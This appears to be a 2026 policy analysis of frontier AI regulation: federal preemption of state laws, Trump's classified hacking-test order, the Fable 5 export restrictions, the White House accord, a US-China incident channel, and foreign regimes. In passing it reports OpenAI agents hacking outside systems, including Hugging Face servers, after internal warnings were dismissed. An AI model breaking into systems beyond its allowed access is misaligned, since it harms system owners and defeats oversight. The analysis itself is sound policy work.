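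States probably could not have avoided the clause by rewording their laws. Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that California could not use a ban on selling certain pork to control how slaughterhouses operated. A court might likewise have rejected a rule on AI products that companies could follow only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock concludes that the draft as written would do more harm than good, but that it would be reasonable to replace state transparency and audit rules one for one with similar federal rules.

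The FRONTIER Act comes close to that exchange. It would override only state requirements about catastrophic risk that govern what developers disclose, who audits them and which incidents they report. It would probably override SB 27's monthly reporting requirement and AB 1's requirement for resident auditors, but probably not SB 27's waiting period and compute cap, because those limit what a developer does with its models and computers.

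The narrower clause still leaves a gap, because it protects all AI developers from state rules on these subjects, while the federal duties would apply only above 10^26 FLOP. A state could not require the developer of a small model to report on the risk that it could help design a pathogen, and the federal law would not require this either. Newsom warned about a similar gap when he vetoed SB 1047.

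The change could also leave a period with few rules. The preemption clause has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. But large developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the government would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect. The clause also has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft.

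### Trump's testing order and the Fable 5 restrictions

President Trump's administration began 2026 opposed to new AI rules. At a February AI summit in India, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of national AI sovereignty, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The administration's position shifted after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine new models before release, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported.

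Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the change followed calls from David Sacks and technology executives.

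*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order Trump signed on 2 June, uses a capability threshold and does not mention compute. It requires agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The test directly measures one dangerous ability, and keeping it secret makes it harder for companies to train their models to the test. But developers cannot look up the threshold, so they may have to ask the government whether their models are covered.

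Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still question whether the government might use these reviews to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions from developers. Companies that want government contracts or goodwill may find it hard to refuse.

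The timing of the order's review protects outside users more than people exposed to internal risks. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. If the order had existed then, a full 30-day review would have started 12 days after the known date of internal use. A company that never planned to release a model would have no release date from which to count the 30 days. The order lets developers consult the government about models still under development, but doesn't require them to.

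Ten days after signing an order that ruled out mandatory approval, the administration used export-control powers to bar foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5. Bullock explains that, in practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw public access entirely. The government acted because it feared a security weakness, but it used powers written for other purposes and gave Anthropic no regular process for responding.

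People who want the government to be able to stop dangerous models can cite the episode as a reason for firmer federal law, because officials needed that power and had to improvise it. So can people who worry about government overreach, because an improvised power has few limits. The FRONTIER Act would address both concerns by giving the Commerce Secretary a defined power and making it the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might not apply if officials gave a different reason, such as ordinary export policy.

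### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of protection it recommends for frontier models:

- Internal controls would monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in deployment. They would cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other computer systems.
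- A separate internal team would check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent auditor or evaluator would assess the controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board would receive reports from everyone involved.

The accord therefore starts earlier than Trump's testing order, and its last layer could help if executives ignored warnings from their staff. But it imposes no regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The document acknowledges that legislators may eventually want to make its measures law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

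On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is accurate, a second internal team would help only if the executives listened to it or had to answer to someone who did. The board committee might press them to listen.

Despite its name, the accord sets no limit on superintelligence. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and asked Congress to put the term into law. If Congress agreed, a bill to ban superintelligence would need to make clear that it did not cover ordinary AI, such as spam filters.

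### The incident channel with China

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on two smaller steps during Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September: a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one uses the terms "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while the Chinese one uses "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The difference reflects Trump's choice of words. The two governments planned the next round of talks for November.

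Before the summit, US and Chinese officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. A working channel could be valuable during an incident like the July attack. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's servers, Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation.

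But governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended, and no US federal law specifically required frontier developers to report such incidents. The quoted commitments do not define an incident, promise inspections or limit anyone's models. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026), an Associated Press report, states that the summit produced "no major breakthroughs", though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. The channel is therefore a way to contain the consequences of accidents, and domestic rules would still be needed to prevent them.

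### China, Britain and the United Nations

China's leaders speak more openly than Trump about keeping control of AI. During the visit, Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, as reported in *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published by a national standards committee in September 2025, lists preventing loss of control as one of its principles. The framework is guidance and sets no penalties.

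China's binding rules on generative AI focus on services offered to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. Services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules apply regardless of how capable a model is, but a powerful model used only inside its developer would be exempt. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks but sets no capability limit.

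Britain has relied mostly on expertise and cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, sometimes before release, by agreement with their developers. The tests give officials better evidence than a company's published claims, but the institute has no legal power to demand access or block a model. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it has not passed a law comparable to SB 53.

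The United Nations can coordinate governments but does not supervise developers. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect a laboratory or stop a training run. Their findings could help governments agree on which risks to prevent, a question the US-China commitments leave open.

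### What binds developers, and when

The table gives each measure's last known status. It leaves out the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the British ban, neither of which has become law.

| Measure | What it targets | When it applies | Does it bind developers? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Information on request from training onwards; ban at release | It would | In a Senate committee |
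| Great American AI Act | Frontier models, mainly from large developers | Internal use and release | It would | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for bigger developers | Training, internal use and release | It would | In House committees |
| Trump's testing order | Models with advanced hacking skills | Before release to partners | No | Signed 2 June 2026 |
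| Fable 5 restrictions | Named Anthropic models | After release | Yes | Imposed 12 June 2026 |
| White House accord | Frontier models | Training and deployment | No | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| US-China channel | AI incidents, undefined | After an incident | No | Agreed September 2026 |
| China's generative AI rules | Public services of any capability | When offered to the public | Yes | In force since August 2023 |
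| China's safety framework | AI risks, including loss of control | Throughout a system's life | No | Published September 2025 |
| British testing | Frontier models | Before and after release | No | Operating |
| UN panel and dialogue | Non-military AI | No duties on developers | No | Created August 2025 |

California and, less certainly, the EU impose the clearest binding duties before release. An American developer with an unreleased frontier model therefore has more specific duties to California, and possibly to the EU, than to the US federal government.

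The federal government can still act quickly against one company, as it did with Fable 5. But it could do so only because it knew about the model, which Anthropic had already released. If companies don't have to report internal models, officials may have the power to stop a model but not know it exists.

### Does competition with China rule out stricter laws?

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. He said the United States led China "by a lot" and rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control the technology, Roll Call reported.

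Someone who thinks AI is dangerous can still make a serious version of this argument. Suppose a country with a more capable model gains a lasting military and economic advantage. If American law slowed American companies while Chinese companies continued, the most dangerous models might still arrive, but under a government that Americans could not vote out or sue. The United States would also have less influence over any later agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that the American lead is six months, which would leave little room for delay.

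Supporters of stricter rules can reply that a lead does little good if the developer cannot protect or control the model. A thief who copied the weights could erase that lead in a day, and a model that attacked infrastructure would harm the country that built it as well as its rivals. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement could reduce both countries' fear that caution would leave them behind, if each could verify the other's compliance.

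The competition argument is strongest against an unverified limit on how capable American models may become, because the limit would directly slow one side. It is much weaker against a duty to report internal incidents or protect stored weights. A quarterly report should take little time away from research, and better security would help preserve whatever lead the United States has. Very high security, such as RAND's SL5, would slow companies down, but the United States, as the country most worried about Chinese competition, also has the most reason to stop Chinese spies from stealing its best models.
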